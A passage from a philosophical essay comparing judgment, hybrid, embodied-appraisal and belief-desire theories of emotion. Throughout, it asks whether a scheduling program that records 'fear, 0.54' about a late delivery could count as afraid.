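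If appraisal is also part of the emotion, the program has A without B, so it isn't afraid, and 0.54 measures only the strength of the appraisal. Even if the record could reorder the queue, the program would still lack the physiological reactions that Lazarus includes in B. However, he lists whether bodily activity should be a defining feature of emotion among the basic issues a theory has to address.

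## Solomon and Nussbaum: emotion as a judgment of value

Lazarus held that fear includes the racing heart and the impulse to flee as well as the appraisal behind them. On the judgment-identity reading, fear is the appraisal alone. The ancient Stoics held a version of this view, and the American philosophers Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum revived it in the late twentieth century. The Stoics also thought these judgments are always false, because they give great importance to things outside a person's control, and so advised people to rid themselves of emotions. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum agrees that emotions are judgments that give importance to such things, but she does not accept that people should rid themselves of emotions.

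### What Solomon meant by "judgment"

Solomon began by attacking the idea that emotions are bodily feelings that simply happen to people. Ratcliffe describes one of Solomon's early arguments in *Not Passion's Slave*, a review of Solomon's essay collection of the same name. Suppose a woman is angry with a colleague because she believes he has been slandering her. When she learns that he has not, her heart may go on pounding for a while, but she is no longer angry with him. Solomon concluded that her anger was her judgment that he had wronged her, not the pounding. The example supports only the claim that her anger was not the pounding, since the anger would also vanish if the judgment merely sustained it. In *The Passions* (1976), Solomon allowed that feelings usually accompany emotions, but called these feelings "the ornamentation of emotion, not its essence" (quoted in *Bodily Feeling in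 Emotion*, 2010).

In his chapter of *Thinking about Feeling* (2004), Solomon complained that people had mistaken his slogan "Emotions are judgments" for his whole theory. He thought of an emotion as a complex of many judgments, which a person need not make consciously, deliberate over or put into words. Animals make such judgments when they find something worth eating or chasing. He avoided the word "belief" because an emotion is at least partly an experience, and nobody experiences a belief. A belief is also always a belief that something is so, whereas an emotion can simply be about a thing, as when Fred hates spinach.

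### Nussbaum's four premises

Nussbaum gives a more explicit argument, most compactly in an essay called *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*. She builds it on the death of her mother in 1992. Nussbaum was lecturing in Dublin when she learned by telephone that her mother, who was recovering from an operation, might die. She flew home the next day and found that her mother had died shortly before she could reach the hospital. In the meantime she had felt fear, hope and anger, and then she felt grief. Her opponents think of such emotions as unthinking forces, like gusts of wind. She argues against them from four premises:

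1. Emotions have objects. Her fear was about her mother, whereas a wind is not about the things it strikes. Without an object, fear would be mere trembling.
2. An emotion involves a way of seeing its object. Her fear and her grief were about the same woman, but in fear she saw her mother as threatened, with some chance of escape, and in grief as lost.
3. Emotions rest on beliefs. Following Aristotle, Nussbaum says that fear requires the beliefs that something bad is coming, that it is serious, that one is not in a position to prevent it, and that the outcome is still uncertain. Anger requires the belief that someone has willingly done significant damage. She was angry with the flight attendants for smiling, but the anger faded when she reflected that they had meant no offence.
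4. These beliefs concern the person's own flourishing. There are many wonderful mothers in the world, but Nussbaum grieved for the one who was part of her life. She calls such evaluations eudaimonistic, from the Greek word for flourishing. They need not be selfish, since she loved her mother for her mother's own sake.

Nussbaum recognizes that all this could be true even if emotions were not judgments. The beliefs might be necessary or sufficient for an emotion without being identical with it, or they might be only one part of it. She argues that they cannot be only an external cause because they determine which emotion a person has. This argument is weak because a cause can determine what kind of thing its effect is without being part of it, as with the burn scar. Her first premise is harder for a purely causal theorist to accommodate. If grief is a feeling that a judgment sets off, the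 theorist has to explain how the feeling itself can be about the mother.

### Judgment as assent to an appearance

Nussbaum takes her account of judgment from the Stoics, for whom a judgment is an assent to an appearance. When something strikes a person as being so, she can accept the appearance, reject it or leave the question open, and it becomes her judgment only if she accepts it. Aristotle's example is the sun, which looks about a foot wide. Most children accept this appearance, but an adult who knows some astronomy rejects it, even though the sun looks no bigger to him.

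During the flight home, Nussbaum kept having the thought that her mother had died, but she could neither accept nor reject it because she did not know whether it was true. She had accepted that her mother was in danger. On her account, she was therefore afraid on the plane but not yet grieving. Her grief began when she stood beside the body and accepted the loss.

Nussbaum identifies grief with accepting that a person whom she deeply loved, and who was central to her life, has died. A stranger could accept that her mother, Betty Craven, had died, and Nussbaum agrees that accepting only this could at most cause grief.

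### Why the judgment and nothing else

Nussbaum first argues that accepting such a loss is sufficient for grief. She imagines telling the nurses that someone she deeply loves is dead and that she is not disturbed at all. She thinks that, unless she were hiding her feelings, she would be in denial or would have accepted only the bare fact of the death. If she is right, acceptance guarantees grief. But that would also be true if acceptance always caused grief, so this step does not establish that the two are the same thing.

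She then argues that such an effect could not be a trembling hand or a fluttering stomach, because these are not about anyone and her grief is about her mother. Whatever grieves must be able to represent her mother and her mother's importance, and Nussbaum sees no reason to assign that ability to anything but the capacity to judge. She also denies that the judgment came first. In her account, she did not calmly accept that her mother had died and then start grieving, because accepting it was itself the upheaval. This may accurately describe the experience, but introspection is a poor guide to timing. A feeling that followed the judgment by a fraction of a second could easily seem simultaneous with it.

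Finally, Nussbaum argues that grief requires no bodily feelings. If doctors had found that her pulse never went above sixty, nobody would have concluded that she was not grieving. She sometimes felt exhausted and sometimes unnaturally awake, but neither feeling was necessary to her grief. Other feelings, such as the feeling that life is empty without a certain person, may well be essential to some emotions, but she regards these feelings as judgments.

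Her examples show that grief can occur without any one bodily change, but not that it can occur with no bodily changes at all. William James imagined an emotion without any of its bodily feelings and drew the opposite conclusion from hers. It is also not obvious that a feeling of emptiness is only a judgment. *The problem of affectivity in cognitive theories of emotion* (2002) argues that evaluations typically induce emotional feelings and do not contain them.

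### Judging without emotion

A calm judgment that something is dangerous seems to be a counterexample to the judgment-identity reading. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* points out, the judgment that an icy road is dangerous need not be an emotion. Someone watching the weather forecast at home can make it calmly. Solomon would say that emotional judgments are relatively intense and concern matters in which people have invested themselves. But if "intense" refers to how the judgment feels, he has added feeling to the judgment. Nussbaum avoids this by requiring a particular set of beliefs, including one about the person's own flourishing, which the viewer at home lacks.

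A judgment can meet her condition and still be calm. Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* accepts that judging that one has been wronged might cause anger, but doubts that the judgment could simply be an episode of anger. The doubt remains when the judgment concerns what matters most to a person. A smoker might judge that her habit will probably kill her before her daughter grows up. She wants very much to see her daughter grow up, knows that she may be unable to quit, and has bought life insurance for this reason. She says all this sincerely and feels no fear.

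Nussbaum can reply, as she does about the calm mourner, that the smoker has not fully accepted what she herself is saying. This is sometimes true, since people do repeat bad news before they take it in. But the smoker reasons and plans as though she believes it, so Nussbaum needs some sign other than calmness that she doesn't. If calmness is the only sign, no calm person could be a counterexample, and "full acceptance" would mean acceptance that upsets the person. The emotion would then be a judgment together with being upset, which is not what Nussbaum set out to defend.

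Grief that fades raises a similar difficulty, which *Upheavals of Thought* takes up. Ten years later, a daughter may still judge that her mother, whom she loved deeply, is dead, but the judgment no longer overwhelms her. One possible answer is that the judgment has changed, because the daughter has rebuilt her life and her mother is no longer as central to it. That is plausible for many people, but Nussbaum would then have to find a change in what the mourner judges whenever grief subsides.

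### Fear of flying

The opposite problem is that people can fear what they judge harmless. Some are afraid of flying although they know no form of transport is safer. Philosophers call such an emotion recalcitrant, because it persists despite the person's considered judgment. Ronald de Sousa, also in *Thinking about Feeling*, concludes that believing something to be dangerous is neither necessary nor sufficient for fearing it. He compares these fears to visual illusions, which persist even when the viewer knows they are illusions. He thinks emotions are more like perceptions than judgments.

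On the Stoic account, something can appear a certain way to a person who does not accept the appearance, as the sun still looks small to an astronomer. Nussbaum follows Aristotle in holding that such an appearance can startle a person without yet making her afraid. She therefore could not explain a passenger's weeks of dread before a flight by saying that flying appears dangerous to the passenger, who does not accept the appearance.

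Nussbaum instead says that the passenger holds two conflicting judgments, that flying is safe and that it is dangerous. Lazarus said much the same of his own nervousness on planes. Her reply would also cover a case in Metapsychology's review of her book *Upheavals of Thought*, in which a woman grieves for a violent and abusive partner. The woman may judge that he was important to her life even if her grief conflicts with the values she sincerely professes.

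*Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs* gives this reply some support. It argues that emotions usually respond to changes of belief in a way that sensations do not. For example, a person frightened by a noise in the kitchen usually calms down on learning that it was the refrigerator, but learning that two lines are equal does not stop one from looking longer. The paper also cites evidence that beliefs can be as stubborn as recalcitrant emotions, so a fear's persistence is not enough to show that the fear isn't a judgment.

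Nussbaum's reply implies that the passenger contradicts herself. In Stoic terms, she has both accepted and rejected the appearance that flying is dangerous. People do hold contradictory beliefs, but they usually give one up when they notice the conflict. The passenger is aware of hers and remains afraid. Her fear may be unreasonable, but it does not seem as irrational as sincerely asserting that flying is both safe and unsafe. It is also hard to find evidence, independent of her fear, that she judges flying to be dangerous. She may take the train or write a will before she flies, but a causal theorist would expect fear to make her do these things too.

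Nussbaum's later revision of her theory suggests another reply. To allow for emotions in animals, she relies less on accepting propositions and more on a general ability to see one thing as another, and she thinks this is also enough for some human emotions. The passenger could then be afraid because she sees the plane as a threat, whether or not she accepts that it is one. But this weakens the account of assent. If seeing her mother as lost had been enough for grief, Nussbaum would already have been grieving on her own flight, before she accepted the loss. She would have to explain why fear of flying requires only seeing the plane as a threat, while grief requires accepting the loss.

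### Judgments of the body

Solomon's later work suggests an answer to both objections. He came to think that he had neglected the body. He counted many bodily feelings as judgments themselves, because he did not want to say that an emotion is a judgment plus a feeling. When an angry man tenses his muscles to prepare for a fight, Solomon thought, the feeling of tensing them is part of how the man engages with the person who offended him. He called such feelings "judgments of the body" and compared them to the knowledge involved in a skill, which people often cannot put into words.

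On this view, the passenger judges in words that the plane is safe, but judges with her tense shoulders and grip on the armrest that it is not. The two judgments conflict, but she does not assert a contradiction. The smoker does the opposite, judging the danger in words but not with her body.

Ratcliffe objects that Solomon uses "judgment" so broadly that calling emotions judgments tells us very little. If a person running upstairs judges the height of each step with her body, then the widening of her pupils in fading light might also be a judgment, and a pain in her leg might be the judgment that she cannot climb the stairs. Solomon's opponents could then accept that emotions are judgments and still believe that emotions are bodily feelings.

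Solomon concedes much of this. He says that emotions necessarily involve judgments, but he does not intend the claim that they *are* judgments to exclude desires, intentions and feelings. He defends the claim as a useful way of understanding emotions. That is sensible, but it gives up the strict identity between emotion and judgment, so it no longer follows that anything that makes the right evaluative judgment has the emotion.

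### Whether the scheduling program makes such a judgment

Appraising could by itself amount to having an emotion only on the judgment-identity reading. So whether the scheduling program is afraid depends on whether it judges in the way Nussbaum or Solomon requires.

The program's values have the right pattern for fear, with a counterpart to each of the four beliefs that Nussbaum requires. Late delivery is still in the future, its importance of 0.9 makes it serious, the control value of 0.2 means the program can do little to prevent it, and the likelihood of 0.6 leaves the outcome uncertain.

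The program plainly lacks assent in the Stoic sense. It calculates the likelihood and records the result, with no step at which it could reject the figure or suspend judgment. A designer could add such a step by having the program wait until a second monitor confirmed that the server had failed, but this would cover only the facts. Nussbaum accepted both that her mother had died and that her mother was enormously important, and people sometimes come to reject judgments of importance like the second. The program cannot reject the importance of 0.9, because its designer fixed it.

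The program also has no conception of its own flourishing. It represents a file, a server and a deadline, but not itself or a life that the delivery is part of. In *Compassion*, a later chapter of *Upheavals of Thought*, Nussbaum describes a self made up partly of its attachments to things outside it, which helps explain why a daughter can experience her mother's death as damage to herself. A missed deadline harms whoever is waiting for the file, and even if it also harmed the program, the program would have no record of the harm.

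Philosophers disagree about whether a more elaborate program could have a good of its own. A designer could give it the goal of staying in operation and a model of how each delivery contributes to that goal. Some would say that the program then had something at stake, while others would say that it only had another number to maintain. They also disagree about whether the existing program sees the failure as a threat at all. Numbers whose meaning was assigned by the designer would not meet Adams and Aizawa's condition. Someone who defines judgments by the role they play would more readily accept that the program judges the failure to be a threat, but even then a record that the program never uses would be unlikely to count as a judgment.

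As it stands, the program is not afraid on Nussbaum's original theory, because it neither assents nor has a view of its own flourishing. Her revised theory may not require assent, but the program would still have to see the server failure as bad for itself. Solomon did not require emotional judgments to be conscious, so he could not dismiss the program's calculation just because it might be unconscious. But he also thought an emotion is partly an experience, and nobody knows of any experience in the program. He later required engagement with the world too, which the program lacks, since it records "fear, 0.54" and does nothing about the server.

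## Theories that combine an evaluation with felt affect

Nussbaum denied that grief requires any bodily feeling, but William James had argued more than a century earlier that a person without such feelings would not be grieving. A hybrid theory draws on both views by holding that an emotion consists of an evaluation together with felt affect, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that is often bodily. On this theory, grief is about the person who has died, as Nussbaum insisted, and someone who feels nothing is not grieving.

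A hybrid theory has to say what an emotion requires beyond an evaluation and a feeling that occur together. Suppose a passenger on a ferry in rough weather thinks the crossing is dangerous, and is trembling and nauseous only because she is seasick. She has a negative evaluation and an unpleasant bodily feeling, but she need not be afraid.

### James's subtraction argument

According to common sense, we meet a bear, become frightened and therefore run. In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), James argued instead that seeing the bear directly causes bodily changes, and that our feeling of those changes is the fear.

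James's central argument is a thought experiment in which we imagine a strong emotion and then take away every feeling of its bodily symptoms. When he removes the turmoil in the chest, the flushed face, the clenched teeth and the impulse to act from rage, he finds only a dispassionate judgment that someone deserves punishment. He thinks grief without its tears and the pang in the breastbone is likewise only the recognition that something deplorable has happened.

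If he is right, these emotions require bodily feeling, at least in human beings. The smoker who calmly judged that her habit would probably kill her seems to be a real example of the cold judgment he says would remain without it. But the argument does not show that an emotion is *only* bodily feeling, because removing one essential part would end the emotion even if it had others. Fear without any sense that something is wrong would leave only a pounding heart and weak legs, which a runner also has at the end of a race. A hybrid theorist can accept both results.

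James assumes that people can tell by introspection what an emotion would be like without one of its ingredients, though he admits that some people say their introspection disagrees with his. When he asked people to imagine finding something funny without any feeling of laughter, many replied that they always have to laugh at funny things. James concluded that they had not understood the question. He believed that everyone who understood it would agree with him, which makes it hard for anyone's report to count against him.

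He also assumes that an emotion involves no feelings other than bodily ones. Pineda, in *Are Emotions Valent Embodied Appraisals?*, points out that some philosophers reject this. They think sadness includes an experience of loss as well as bodily feelings. If they are right, subtracting the bodily feelings would still leave something felt. Pineda does not take a side.

In 1884 James considered only emotions with a distinct bodily expression, and set aside feelings such as the delight of solving a problem, which he thought might not involve the body at all. He later took a stricter view, saying in a passage quoted by The Open University that our pleasure in a neat proof is hardly emotional unless we laugh at its neatness. His earlier view leaves more room for a hybrid theory in which the felt part of an emotion is not always bodily. James also thought that human beings could not conceive of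 having an emotion without a body, but he did not think such an emotion was a contradiction. We can therefore conclude little from his argument about creatures built differently from us.

### Adding a feeling to an evaluation

In *Emotion* (1980), William Lyons argues that a person is in an emotional state when her evaluation of her situation causes abnormal changes in her body. The evaluation determines which emotion it is, so fear and anger can differ even if the heart races equally in both. On this theory the ferry passenger is not afraid, because the boat's motion, not her evaluation of the crossing, made her sick.

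But it isn't enough for the evaluation to cause the bodily change. Suppose the passenger judges the deck to be dangerous and calmly goes below, where the stuffy air makes her sick. Her evaluation has caused an abnormal bodily change, but she still isn't afraid. Lyons would have to require that the evaluation cause the change in the right way, presumably not by leading her into a stuffy cabin. It is difficult to say exactly which causal routes count, and this problem isn't limited to theories of emotion.

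Lyons's theory also answers James only in part, because it requires a disturbed body but not felt affect. Bodily changes can go unnoticed, as a rise in blood pressure can, and Lyons allows that someone may be angry without feeling the changes his anger involves. On this account, a person could lose every feeling that James subtracts and still be angry, as long as his body remained disturbed.

Patricia Greenspan treats feeling as part of emotion. In *Emotions and Reasons* (1988), she describes fear as discomfort directed at the thought that one is in danger. The seasick passenger's discomfort is about her stomach, not the danger of the crossing, so on this account it isn't fear. Moving her below deck doesn't change this, because her discomfort is still not about danger, whatever caused it.

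Greenspan does not require the person to believe the evaluative thought. One of her examples is someone who fears a dog he knows is harmless. The thought that the dog may hurt him stays in his mind and makes him uncomfortable. Her view explains recalcitrant emotions without the contradictory judgments that Nussbaum had to attribute to the fearful flyer. It also explains why the smoker lacks the emotion, since he believes the evaluation but is not uncomfortable about it.

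Much then depends on what makes discomfort *about* a thought. If the discomfort is about the thought only because the thought caused it, Greenspan has the same difficulty as Lyons. But on her view the discomfort also keeps the thought in mind and gives the person a reason to do something about the danger. The man watches the dog and crosses the road, whereas the nauseated passenger looks for a basin. These effects help distinguish discomfort about danger from discomfort that merely accompanies a thought of danger. They can be missing in someone too frightened to do anything, however, so they are better as evidence that discomfort is about a thought than as a definition of what makes it so.

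### Feelings that are already evaluations

Peter Goldie, in *The Emotions* (2000), calls such accounts add-on theories because they start with a thought that could occur without feeling and then add a feeling to it. He denies that emotions are formed this way. In his example, a zoo visitor thinks a caged gorilla is dangerous but is not afraid of it. She notices that the cage door is open, and a moment later she connects the two thoughts. She may still say only "that gorilla is dangerous", but Goldie holds that she now thinks of the danger in a new way, and that her feeling is part of this way of thinking. He calls thinking of the gorilla in this way "feeling towards" it.

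The example does not quite establish this. The visitor has also realized that the gorilla can reach *her*, so Nussbaum could explain the change as a new judgment about the visitor's own safety. Goldie later gave the better example of a scientist who knows all about the dangers of ice but has never felt fear. When she slips and becomes afraid, she seems to understand a danger that she could already describe perfectly. Greenspan could still reply that the scientist has the same thought as before and is now uncomfortable about it.

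The two views disagree about what remains when James imagines an emotion without its feeling. If the feeling is an addition to a thought, the cold judgment that remains was there all along. Goldie thinks it is a different state that replaces the original one. Nobody can remove a musical note's pitch and keep its loudness, though one can describe the loudness alone or play a different sound that is equally loud. Similarly, on Goldie's view, someone who imagines her fear without any feeling has imagined a different state about the same danger.

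If the evaluation and the feeling are one state, nothing needs to unite them, which is the main attraction of this view. But Goldie then has to explain how a person can think of the same danger calmly today and fearfully tomorrow, having learned nothing in between. An add-on theory explains this simply, since the evaluation has stayed the same and a feeling has been added to it.

Bennett Helm also thinks the feeling and the evaluation are inseparable, but he explains more fully how a feeling can evaluate anything. In *Emotional Reason* (2001), he describes emotions as felt evaluations. To be afraid is to be pained by a danger, and this pain is how the danger strikes the person as mattering. A single pang would not show that something matters to her, so Helm looks at the pattern of her emotions. If she is afraid that a storm will ruin her garden, she ought to feel relief if the garden survives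 and disappointment if it doesn't. Her garden matters to her partly because her feelings follow such a pattern. Helm thinks that her valuing the garden and her feelings about it depend on each other, and that neither comes first.

The pattern also helps distinguish fear from seasickness in the ferry example. A passenger who is only seasick will not feel better on hearing that the storm has turned away if the boat is still rolling. The smoker example does not refute Helm either, because the smoker's love for her daughter can show itself in many other emotions, and one missing fear does not break the pattern. Helm can agree that the smoker's life matters to her while denying that her calm judgment is the kind of evaluation that occurs in fear.

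### Prinz and perceptions of the body

Jesse Prinz, in *Gut Reactions* (2004), also holds that the feeling itself is the evaluation, but he stays much closer to James. Pineda explains Prinz's theory by distinguishing what a mental state registers from what it represents. A state registers whatever reliably sets it off, and it represents what it has the function of carrying information about. For instance, people recognize dogs by their barking and four legs, but their concept of a dog represents an animal with a certain biological make-up, which nobody can see. Similarly, fear registers a racing heart and other bodily changes, but it represents danger, because our bodies evolved to react to danger with those changes. Prinz therefore calls emotions embodied appraisals. He holds that emotions represent what Lazarus called core relational themes, but he drops the separate evaluations that Lazarus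 thought led to emotions.

For Prinz, a single perception of the body is both the evaluation and the feeling, so he does not need to join the two. The perception can also be simple even though danger is complicated. A car's radar detector gives a plain beep when the police are measuring speed, and the beep has no separate parts that mean "police" and "radar". On this account, a feeling can represent an insult or a loss without the person first assessing relevance, congruence and control. However, the theory has trouble with the seasick passenger. If the rolling of the boat happened to produce exactly the bodily changes typical of fear, Prinz would have to say that she was afraid and that her fear misrepresented its cause.

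Pineda thinks appraisal theories explain emotions better than Prinz's theory does. One of his objections to Prinz is that evolution selects a trait for its effects, not its causes. A racing heart helps an animal escape, but for Prinz it comes before the fear, so the fear seems to contribute nothing to the escape. Prinz could reply that fear helps the animal monitor its body, but he denies that emotions have the function of carrying information about the body.

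This objection exposes a gap in Prinz's theory, but it may be possible to fill. A burglar alarm's function is to respond to burglars, but nobody would install one if people ignored the noise. Similarly, Prinz needs fear to have some useful effect after the bodily changes. A walker who has jumped back from a snake still has to decide whether to run and whether to use the same path tomorrow, and feeling afraid could well influence both decisions.

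Pineda's argument about jealousy is more damaging. Prinz thinks jealousy uses the same bodily changes as anger, which the thought of infidelity has learned to trigger. He compares jealousy to a spy's cough, which can't be explained by the original function of coughing. But if both emotions feel the same in the body, only the person's evaluation of the situation distinguishes them. Prinz replies that many other things can trigger jealousy, such as a lover's late nights at work or an unfamiliar perfume. Pineda answers that the perfume makes someone jealous only if they take it as a sign of infidelity. Prinz therefore seems to need the appraisals he wanted to do without.

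A similar point applies to learned fears, such as the fear of examinations, which evolution did not prepare anyone to have. Prinz suggests that a child who is often frightened in dark rooms comes to think "I'm in danger" there, until the thought alone can trigger fear. Pineda wonders whether a child who avoided darkness and snakes would grow up without a proper concept of danger. Even if Prinz is right, a student who fears an examination first evaluates it as dangerous, then undergoes bodily changes, and then feels them, which is the same order that appraisal theorists describe.

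Appraisal theories can also explain why some frightened people run, some fight and others freeze. Pineda suggests that the response may depend on how well people think they can cope. Prinz can only say that there are several kinds of fear, each with its own bodily changes, which does not explain why a person has one kind rather than another.

Pineda accepts that James might be right that bodily feelings are all anyone feels in an emotion, but he points out that an appraisal theorist can agree. An emotional episode could begin with an appraisal, continue with bodily changes and become conscious only when the person feels those changes. The subtraction argument would then be correct about the feeling component but not about the whole episode. Prinz also relies on evidence from the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux that a snake-like shape can start a fear response before the visual cortex has identified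 it. As Pineda notes, this rules out a prior appraisal only if appraisals require concepts, and most appraisal theorists deny that they do.

Drugs are harder for Pineda to explain, because they seem to change people's emotions by acting directly on the body. He suggests that a drug may produce the feelings of an emotion without the rest of it, or that the bodily changes the drug causes may feed back into appraisal.

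### Where the unpleasantness comes from

Fear is unpleasant, and it makes people want to be rid of whatever is causing it. A perception of the body need not be unpleasant or motivate anyone, so Prinz adds a valence marker, an inner command meaning "More of this!" or "No more of this!". His final theory is that an emotion is an embodied appraisal together with such a marker. Pineda replies that if the appraisal and the marker are two different states, nothing in the theory prevents one from occurring without the other. Fear could even come with "More of this!", and Prinz could not explain why it usually doesn't. Prinz started with a single state that was both a feeling and an evaluation, but he now needs to explain how two states are joined.

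Pineda thinks appraisal theories avoid the problem because an emotion's pleasantness or unpleasantness results from appraisal. Lazarus, for example, derived it from goal congruence. This explains why fear counts as a negative emotion, but it does not obviously explain why fear feels bad. The smoker judges that her death would obstruct one of her dearest goals, yet she does not feel bad about it. Appraisal theorists can say that such a judgment normally causes an unpleasant feeling, but then the judgment and the feeling are again two states, one causing the other, much as in Lyons's theory.

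### Clore and Ortony: appraisals as descriptions

The psychologists Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony do not claim that an appraisal causes a feeling, so they do not ask how it would. Their view goes back to a theory they developed with Allan Collins, which later became popular with programmers. The theory, set out in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, sorts emotions by whether a person is reacting to an event, to someone's responsibility for an event, or to an object. Fear is displeasure at the prospect of an undesirable event, and anger combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of whoever was responsible for it.

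Clore and Ortony read this as an account of what anger is like and what sort of situation it fits, though it could also be read as an account of how displeasure and disapproval produce anger. For them, to be angry is to experience a situation as both undesirable and someone's fault. On Moors's interpretation, they keep appraisal as a component of the emotional episode, specifically as part of the content of the feeling, but give up the claim that it causes the other components. This is a minority position. The psychologist Tobias Brosch writes in *Comment* (2013) that the vast majority of appraisal theorists consider appraisals to be causes, and he objects to treating the exceptions as typical.

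Moors finds the position puzzling because Clore and Ortony use the same appraisal variables to describe both a situation and a feeling. For example, a husband is responsible for an undesirable remark, and his wife experiences it as undesirable and as his fault. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the situation and the feeling matched without any mental process that translated one into the other. A situation can also fit the description without the person feeling the emotion, as when a heavy sleeper is not afraid of a burglar in the hall.

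The best reply for Clore and Ortony is that some process leads from the situation to the feeling, but it doesn't work by computing values on these variables. A physicist can describe how a cyclist stays upright with an equation that relates the angle of the handlebars to the lean of the bicycle. Something in the cyclist's brain and muscles makes her movements fit the equation, but she need not calculate either angle. Similarly, the wife could become angry through a combination of memories, habits and half-noticed details of her husband's tone. "Undesirable" and "his fault" would correctly describe her anger, even though neither judgment was a step in producing it.

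This reply works against anyone who thinks that a separate set of appraisal values must exist before the feeling, but less well against Moors, whose functional definition of appraisal also covers evaluations retrieved from memory. She also defines representation broadly, as whatever we need to explain why the same input can lead to different outputs. The wife's anger depends on what she cares about, since the same remark would not have angered a woman who despised her own job. Something in her must therefore be sensitive to her concerns, and Moors could call that appraisal.

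Clore and Ortony can accept this sensitivity and still disagree with Moors about whether the wife's mind contains distinct values for relevance, congruence and agency that cause her anger. If it does not, appraisal variables are useful for classifying emotions but a poor guide to what causes a particular one.

### What the scheduling program lacks

On an add-on theory, the scheduling program has at most the evaluative half of fear. Greenspan's theory makes that half easier to attain than Nussbaum's does, because it allows a person to fear something without believing it is dangerous. The program's inability to accept or reject its own estimates therefore no longer counts against it. But fear also requires discomfort about the missed deadline, and there is no reason to think the program feels any. Adding a penalty score would not help unless the program felt the score as unpleasant.

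Lyons's theory is easier for a machine to satisfy, because it does not require feelings. If a designer made the entry "fear, 0.54" speed up the computer's fan and raise its power supply to an unusual level, an evaluation would have caused an abnormal physical change in the machine. Lyons could reply that he meant changes in a living body, but he would need to explain why only living bodies count. If the reason is that living bodies can feel such changes, feeling matters more to emotion than his definition suggests.

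For Goldie and Helm, the program's evaluation is not even part of an emotion. An evaluation without feeling is a different kind of state from the evaluation in fear, just as James's cold judgment replaced rage and was not part of it. To make the program afraid, an engineer would have to build something that evaluated events by feeling them, because adding a feeling to the present calculation would not work. Helm would also object to the importance value of 0.9. The delivery would matter to the program only if the program had a pattern of felt evaluations in which fear of missing the deadline went with relief at meeting it, and a designer cannot create that pattern by typing in a number.

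Prinz would say that the program uses the wrong kind of information. It calculates the likelihood of a late delivery from its goals and the state of a server, but it perceives no changes in a body of its own. A simpler machine with no table of goals could come closer to his account if it monitored its own temperature and voltage to detect threats to itself. It would still need something that acted as a command to make the threat stop.

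On Clore and Ortony's view, "fear, 0.54" may be a correct description of the program's situation, because the program faces the prospect of an undesirable event. The entry would also describe a feeling, but only if the program had one.

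## Reisenzein: emotion as the output of comparing beliefs with desires

Hybrid theorists say an emotion includes both an evaluation and a feeling. In *Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind* (2009), the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein argues that it is only a signal, which people normally experience as a feeling. On his account, a belief and a desire cause the signal, and the person does not also have to judge that anything is good or bad.

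Reisenzein starts from the belief-desire theory of emotion, which the philosopher Alexius Meinong proposed in an early form in 1894. In Reisenzein's example, Mary is happy that Mr Schroiber has won an election. She wanted him to win and has come to believe that he did. Supporters of the theory disagree about how these two states relate to her happiness. Marks thinks her happiness is just the belief together with the desire. Green thinks the two fuse into a new state, and Cristiano Castelfranchi and Maria Miceli think her happiness also includes a feeling. Reisenzein follows Meinong in holding that the belief and the desire cause her happiness, which is distinct from both.

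### The two comparators

Reisenzein sketches a computational model to explain how a belief and a desire could produce happiness. He borrows the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that the mind stores sentences in an inner language. To believe something is to have a sentence for it in a "belief store", and to desire it is to have the sentence in a "desire store". The stores are a metaphor for what the mind does with a sentence. For example, it reasons from the sentences it believes and uses them to make plans. New beliefs first go into a separate store.

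Mary could have the right belief and the right desire without being happy, because something in her must also detect that what she now believes is what she wanted. Reisenzein therefore adds a belief-belief comparator and a belief-desire comparator. When Mary hears the result on the news, they work as follows:

1. The sentence "Schroiber wins the election" enters the store for new beliefs.
2. The belief-belief comparator checks it against her old beliefs. She expected him to lose, so the comparator finds a conflict and produces a signal that she feels as surprise. If she had expected him to win, it would have produced a signal of confirmation.
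3. At the same time, the belief-desire comparator checks the sentence against her desires. It finds a match and produces a signal that she feels as pleasure. If she had wanted him to lose, she would have felt displeasure.
4. The signals draw her attention to the result. Her mind deletes the old belief, which was false, and the old desire, which the result has fulfilled.

In a fuller version, the comparators work with degrees of belief and desire. Mary gave Schroiber's victory a probability of 0.05 and wanted it with a strength of 50, on a scale from −100 to 100. Once she is certain of the victory, the unexpectedness signal is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the desiredness signal is 1 × 50 = 50.

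Reisenzein argues that people would need such comparators even if they had no emotions. Anyone who acts on beliefs and desires has to give up beliefs that prove false and goals already reached, which requires detecting them first. This is a good reason to think that comparators of some kind exist, but a weaker reason to think that their outputs are what we call emotions.

### Why the output is a signal

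Mary could in principle reach the same result by reasoning that she wanted Schroiber to win, that she now believes he has won, and that one of her desires is therefore fulfilled. Reisenzein finds this implausible, partly because people do not notice such thoughts before they feel pleased, though unconscious reasoning would go unnoticed too. His argument from small children is stronger. They seem to be pleased when they succeed and surprised when they turn out to be wrong, but they acquire the concepts of belief and desire, which this reasoning requires, only between about three and five. The reasoning would also have to cover every new belief, compare it with many old ones at once and keep track of degrees of belief and desire. And if Mary had already concluded that her desire was fulfilled, a feeling that carried the same information would be of no use to her.

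He concludes that the comparators are innate brain mechanisms that work automatically. Like a sensation of tone or temperature, their output varies in kind and intensity but has no internal structure, so no part of it stands for Schroiber or the election. Reisenzein calls such signals non-conceptual, and he calls them metarepresentations because they carry information about a person's own beliefs and desires. In *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion* (2009), he likens the comparators to sense organs. We have sensors for the world and for the body, and on his theory we also have sensors for the state of our beliefs and desires. James, by contrast, took feelings to be perceptions of the body.

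Reisenzein identifies emotions with the signals because of their central place in the causal chain. Beliefs and desires cause the signals, which help to cause shifts of attention, conscious feelings, facial expressions, bodily changes and actions. In *What is an Emotion in the Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion?* (2012), he adds that beliefs and desires alone cannot explain how emotions feel or how strong they are. For example, relief is pleasant, although the aversion behind it is unpleasant if it feels like anything. Two people can also be equally certain of good news while one is mildly pleased and the other is overjoyed. The strength of the desire might explain that difference, but the strength of fear depends on both belief and desire, so he attributes it to a further state that both cause.

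Reisenzein often calls these signals feelings, but he allows that some are too weak to become conscious. So by his definition, a person can have an emotion without feeling it.

### Seven emotions and their strength

By Reisenzein's definitions, a person who becomes certain of something is happy about it if she wants it and unhappy if she is averse to it. If she is uncertain, she feels hope or fear instead. She is surprised when something she believed turns out to be false. If she also wanted it, she is disappointed, and if she was averse to it, she is relieved.

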